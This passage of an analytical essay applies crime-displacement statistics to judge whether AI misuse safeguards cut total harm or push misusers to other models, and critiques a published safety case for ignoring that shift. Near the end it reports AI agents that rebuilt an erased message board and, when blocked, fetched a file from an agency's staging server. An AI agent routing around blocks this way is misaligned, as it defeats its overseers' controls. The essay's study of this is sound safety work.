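Victim counts are in principle the best guide to net harm. A count of fraud victims, for example, includes people defrauded with any model, so it covers harm by fraudsters who switched models and by newcomers who replaced those who quit. Researchers don't need to find out where anyone went.

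Many victims never report what happened, and others report it months later. A publicity campaign can increase reports without any increase in crime. The effect of one company's safeguard may also be too small to detect. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, test whether a change is larger than chance would explain. They treat crimes as independent events and estimate the chance variation in a comparison from the square root of the sum of all the counts in it.

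Suppose a country records 100,000 frauds a year, and 100,000 cases of another crime that serves as the control. With a year of data before the safeguard and a year after, the four counts total 400,000, and the square root of that total is about 632. Fraud would have to fall by roughly 1,240 cases, about twice that square root, relative to the control before chance became an unlikely explanation. If one company's users commit 1% of all frauds and its safeguard stops half of those, the fall is only 500 cases.

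Victim counts are more likely to show the effect of a safeguard when several companies adopt it together, or when the harm is concentrated on one service, as with Grok's images on X. Biological attacks are too rare for victim counts to be useful.

### The displacement quotient applied to AI

The weighted displacement quotient, which compares a treated area, its neighbour and a control area, can be adapted to AI. In an invented example, one provider's model is the treated area and other models are the neighbour. The control is doorstep fraud, which swindlers commit at the victim's home without needing AI.

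| | Before | After | Expected without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams using the provider's model | 400 | 200 | 440 |
| Scams using other models | 600 | 780 | 660 |
| Doorstep frauds | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Doorstep fraud grew by 10%, so the last column assumes that the scams would have grown by 10% too. The quotient is:

(780/1,100 − 600/1,000) ÷ (200/1,100 − 400/1,000) = −0.5

Displacement offset half of the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* adds a second measure, the total net effect, which gives the result as a number of crimes. Here the provider's model accounts for 240 fewer scams than expected and other models for 120 more, so the safeguard prevented a net 120 scams. The provider would have seen misuse of its model fall by half, while total scams were only 11% below the expected 1,100.

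The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* does the same calculation for a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, and finds that a police project prevented about 131 crimes. The police knew which area each crime happened in, but nobody routinely records which model a scammer used, and the victim can't tell. If 90 of the 780 scams in the example came from models on private computers, and investigators failed to identify them as AI-assisted, the quotient would be −0.125, and displacement would seem to have offset an eighth of the gain instead of half.

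According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, the neighbouring area should be somewhere offenders could plausibly go, be similar in size to the treated area, and be free from other influences. An analyst can easily name some models a misuser might switch to but can't list them all. Choosing the right size is just as difficult. If the neighbouring area included 60,000 scams instead of 600, the 120 extra ones would increase the total by only 0.2%, too little to notice. If it covered a single rival, the analyst would miss everyone who went elsewhere. The guide suggests using several areas of different sizes, which for AI could mean counting the closest rivals separately from open-weight models. Those rivals still wouldn't be free from other influences, because they release new models and tighten their own safeguards during the study.

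Displacement can also distort the control. Suppose that 50 of the 100 extra doorstep frauds came from scammers who had lost their accounts and gone back to knocking on doors. Without the safeguard, doorstep fraud would then have grown by 5%, and we would have expected 420 scams with the provider's model and 630 with others. The safeguard therefore prevented 220 scams with the provider's model but caused 150 more with other models and 50 more doorstep frauds, a net reduction of 20 crimes, not 120.

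Even with perfect data, chance could account for much of the result. Wheeler and Ratcliffe use simple differences instead of the quotient's ratios, which become erratic when crime counts are low. They also compare each area with a separate control of similar size. If the analyst splits the doorstep frauds into control groups of 400 and 600 that both grow by 10%, their test also estimates 120 fewer scams, but the plausible range runs from 245 fewer to 5 more. A safeguard that halved the misuse of one model might therefore have left the total unchanged. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because one gang can run hundreds of scams, so the scams aren't independent events.

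### Does the example safety case count people who leave?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. The one that Clymer and colleagues wrote for a hypothetical AI assistant predicts harm instead of looking for it afterwards. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer works as follows:

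1. The developer measures how long testers need to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, including the time penalties for bans described earlier.
2. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed without an AI assistant.
3. Using tests of the model's dangerous abilities, the experts estimate the chance of success with the assistant and no safeguards.
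4. The developer works out how much that chance falls when novices must spend some of their time getting around the safeguards.
5. It multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage per success. The excess over the risk without an assistant is the assistant's uplift.

In symbols, the risk in each situation is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend.

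Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 100 novices a year each work for 60 days and that each success does 1,000 units of harm.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 1,000 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 5,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards that waste 30 of the 60 days | 2% | 2,000 |

The assistant's uplift is 1,000 units, and its safeguards seem to prevent 3,000.

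The calculation leaves out novices who go to other models. It assumes that the number of attempts a year is fixed and that novices make the same requests of the same assistant, only more slowly. It includes other AI models only as tools that testers may use to break the safeguards. If an open-weight model offered a 3% chance of success in the same 60 days, a well-informed novice would switch to it. Expected harm would then be 3,000 units, and the safeguards would have prevented 2,000, a third less than calculated.

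Clymer and colleagues summarize the starting point as a world without this particular assistant, which could include its rivals, but they formally define it as a world with no AI assistant. Adding rivals to the starting point wouldn't be enough. Expected harm would then be 3,000 without the assistant and 2,000 with it, so releasing the assistant would seem to make the world safer, but only because of the assumption that novices waste half their time on it. The developer would also have to let each novice in the calculation choose whichever model gave them the better chance of success. That would require estimates of what rival models can do, such as the AI Security Institute's comparisons of hacking ability.

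The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* aims to show that one assistant adds little risk, and the omission matters less for that purpose. The paper presents its safety case as one possible approach that developers will need to adapt. But a developer could make such a case with safeguards that mostly sent people to someone else's model.

### Accounting for displacement

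Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, recommend "displacement accounting after every countermeasure" because they consider displacement predictable, but they don't explain how to do it. They also study a different subject, AI agents that broke rules without a human telling them to, and exclude cases in which people directed the misuse.

Some AI agents behaved much like displaced offenders. Agents at OpenAI had been using a software repository as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the board, and four days later agents set the board up again. Another agent, blocked from downloading a public file from an Australian agency's main website, fetched it from a server the agency used before publishing changes. Investigators could follow these moves because records showed what the agents did next, whereas a company's records of a person usually stop when it bans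 him for misuse.

Displacement accounting for human misuse could start with a company writing down, before it introduces a safeguard, whom it expects to block and where they are likely to go. An outside body could later check this forecast against matched accounts, prices and victim reports. Without a forecast, anyone could search thousands of possible substitutes and find one where misuse had risen, or one where it had fallen.

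Lemieux and Abouzeid point out why the outside body matters: a company that runs AI agents also controls the records, the labels and the timing of disclosure. They want reports to count the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures. An AI company would likewise have to say how many people it had blocked. Without that total, if a rival found 50 of them among its own users, no one could tell what share of the blocked people that was.
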